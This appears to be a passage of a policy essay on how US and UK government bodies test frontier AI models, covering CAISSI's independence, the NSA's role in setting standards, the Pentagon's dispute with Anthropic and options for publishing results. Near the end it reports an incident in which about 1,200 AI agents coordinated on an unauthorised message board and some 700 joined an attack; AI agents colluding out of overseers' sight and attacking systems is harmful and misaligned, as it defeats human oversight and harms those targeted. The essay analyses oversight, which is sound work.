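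Access returned in October after Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied for it, according to a Telegraph report cited in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). The restored access covered unreleased models from Google DeepMind as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. The Straits Times called the change a sign that the administration was softening its stance on international safety work.

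The American argument for going first is partly persuasive, because a model that finds software flaws will find them in American government systems too, and even close allies spy on one another. The United States could meet this concern with a fixed head start, perhaps two weeks, instead of an open-ended hold. Britain would then still have time to test a model before its release.

When British testers are shut out, Americans lose a source of public information, because UK AISI still publishes findings about named models. Its December 2026 report gave results for GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5.2. An American who wants a government's view of an American model therefore has to get it from UK AISI. A second tester is also a check on the first. If the NSA and UK AISI test the same model and reach different conclusions, at least one of them has missed something, and each has a reason to find out which.

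UK AISI faces some pressure too. It depends on developers' goodwill for access to their models, so it may hesitate to publish a finding that would make a company withdraw that access. Like any government body, it could also lose its freedom to publish if ministers changed their minds.

### Who CAISSI's testers answer to

CAISI's leadership was already unsettled. ABC News reported that the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months in the job and gave no public reason, according to *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026). The head of NIST has been acting director since.

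In October, after the centre became CAISSI, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decision-makers. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre. In November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News cited two former officials who said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

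These accounts rely on unnamed sources, but they agree on the direction. They also give Cairncross's office a large role. He helped order the halt to CAISI's reports, and his office asked American companies to hold models back from Britain. The office also received the developers' customer lists and wrote the letter refusing Protect Democracy's request. If the plan goes ahead, senior testers will report to him too.

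Critics told the Associated Press they feared that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. It could also exaggerate a finding against a company it dislikes. Others argued that being close to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, which would help a body with $10 million a year. Coordination is another fair reason for keeping the centre close to the White House. In the Fable dispute, the Commerce Department, the NSA and the White House all took part in a decision that took one day, and a tester involved in it might have explained how little Amazon's examples went beyond what other models could do.

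Neither report describes an altered finding, and an office's place in government doesn't determine how honestly it reports results. UK AISI has been part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet since July and still publishes. The US agency that crash-tests cars is part of the Transportation Department, whose secretary the president appoints, and it makes its data public, as the Associated Press pointed out. If somebody there changed a result, the manufacturer or an independent laboratory could repeat the test and object. CAISSI's results go to officials and the developer, and the developer will rarely complain about a result that is too favourable. Being able to publish would protect the centre's independence more than moving its staff back to the Commerce Department would.

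Federal officials may soon receive more information. Trump's new AI task force said on October 9 that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to the Straits Times. Congress has not passed a law requiring such reports or deciding who may see them, so the administration can choose who sees them.

### One agency as standard-setter and judge

The NSA has a different problem with independence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA's director both set the standard for a covered frontier model and decide which models meet it. No outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake. The Treasury and CISA help develop the benchmark, but the NSA's director makes the final decision. Once the NSA calls a model covered, it can also ask to see that model up to 30 days before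 the trusted partners do, which gives an intelligence agency that wants early access to models that are good at hacking a reason to set the threshold low.

The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These are nonprofit laboratories that work mainly for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. They already have secure buildings and cleared staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation admits that adding this step would take time and resources.

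This would probably catch technical errors, such as a benchmark that counts a tool crash as a model failure. It would do less to counter political pressure or the NSA's own interest in access. The laboratories would be independent of developers but not of the Defense Department, which includes the NSA and pays for much of their work. The NSA itself sponsors one centre on the federation's list, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses. An assessor that Congress chose and paid would be a better check, if it could hire people with the right clearances.

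The federation's second, simpler proposal is for NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A regional power company could then see whether it qualified, and a rejected applicant could ask which criterion it had failed. The government would not have to name the companies it had accepted.

### A government that is also a customer and an opponent

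A developer that shows the NSA its strongest hacking model is showing it to part of the Defense Department, which has been in a bitter dispute with Anthropic since early 2026. The department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. When Anthropic refused the department's terms, the department designated it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems.

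*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes two court rulings, with opposite outcomes, on designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

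The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about contract terms, not about Anthropic reporting a bad test result, so it is only indirect evidence on whether candour is safe. But the majority's reasoning could worry any developer that keeps its models on its own servers, because every such company can change how its models behave. An evaluation report describes these powers to officials, including how quickly the company can add a filter, which customers it can cut off and what it can see of their use. This would reassure a safety tester, but a military buyer might worry that the supplier could switch off its equipment in a war.

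Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, cites retaliation against AI companies as a reason to doubt the administration's good faith. Anthropic's conduct suggests that fear of retaliation doesn't always stop a company from sharing. While it was fighting the Pentagon in court, it promised the government expanded access to its models and told the NSA about its work on cryptography. It may have judged that refusing would make relations worse, and outsiders can't tell whether it would have shared more with a friendlier government. A smaller company that could not afford two lawsuits might be more guarded.

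Congress could reduce the risk by limiting what officials may do with a report. The 2015 cybersecurity act already forbids governments to use the threat information that companies share under it to regulate those companies' lawful activities. A similar rule for evaluation results would need an exception for purchasing, so that the army, for example, could refuse to buy a model if tests show that it deceives its users. The law could let an agency turn down the model it tested but forbid it to use information the company volunteered as grounds for excluding the company from unrelated contracts. This would be difficult to enforce when the reasons for a decision are classified, because the company would have to prove that officials used its report.

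### What the government could publish or show to others

The Daily Signal reported that the administration has defended its secrecy by citing national security and saying that the framework is still changing. National security is a sound reason to keep the benchmark secret, because a leak would make it less useful as a test and help attackers. Publishing the exact threshold would also let a developer aim just below it. Companies may also share more if they know that a bad score won't be made public before they have fixed the fault.

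These reasons for secrecy don't apply to the procedure, because an attacker gains nothing from knowing when the 30 days begin, how long officials keep transcripts or how a company can appeal. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepts that the government may have good reasons to classify the benchmark but sees "no good reason to hide how the program works". Agencies also shouldn't withhold a document just because it may change, since they routinely revise published rules and can date each version.

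Published criteria could describe what kind of ability makes a model covered without giving the qualifying score. They might say that a model qualifies if it can break into a well-defended network without human help, using tools any professional has. Developers could then plan for a review, and outsiders could object if the criteria ignored biological weapons. Outsiders still couldn't tell whether officials applied the criteria fairly.

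For that, they would need at least a summary of each result. Suppose government testers find that a model breaks into their test network on seven of twenty attempts. Once the developer has added a filter and the testers have checked it, the government could publish the number of attempts, the time limit, whether safeguards were on, and how often the attack worked before and after the filter was added. It would leave out the prompts, the transcripts and the software flaws. The summary might embarrass the developer, which could decline to take part next time if the scheme is voluntary. Officials would therefore probably have to agree on the form of the summary with companies beforehand.

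The aftermath of the Hugging Face attack suggests that much more detail than this is possible. According to the complaint, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on August 26, 2026, about six weeks after the incident. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, another independent evaluator, published their own account, based on about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and that some 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had already been embarrassed, so it had less to lose than a company whose bad result is still secret. But the two reports are good evidence that people can explain a serious failure in public without waiting years.

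Findings too dangerous for any public summary could go to Congress. The five senators suggested an unclassified answer with a classified annex, which is an ordinary arrangement, and the congressional intelligence committees already oversee the NSA. Published procedures can't rule out favouritism, but committee members could detect it by comparing how the agency treated two companies with similar scores. Few members or staff could judge the quality of a hacking test, so they would need help from Congress's own auditors or from outside experts with clearances. The committees also couldn't tell the public what they had read. A member who thought the NSA had cleared a dangerous model could press the agency in private or warn the public without giving details.
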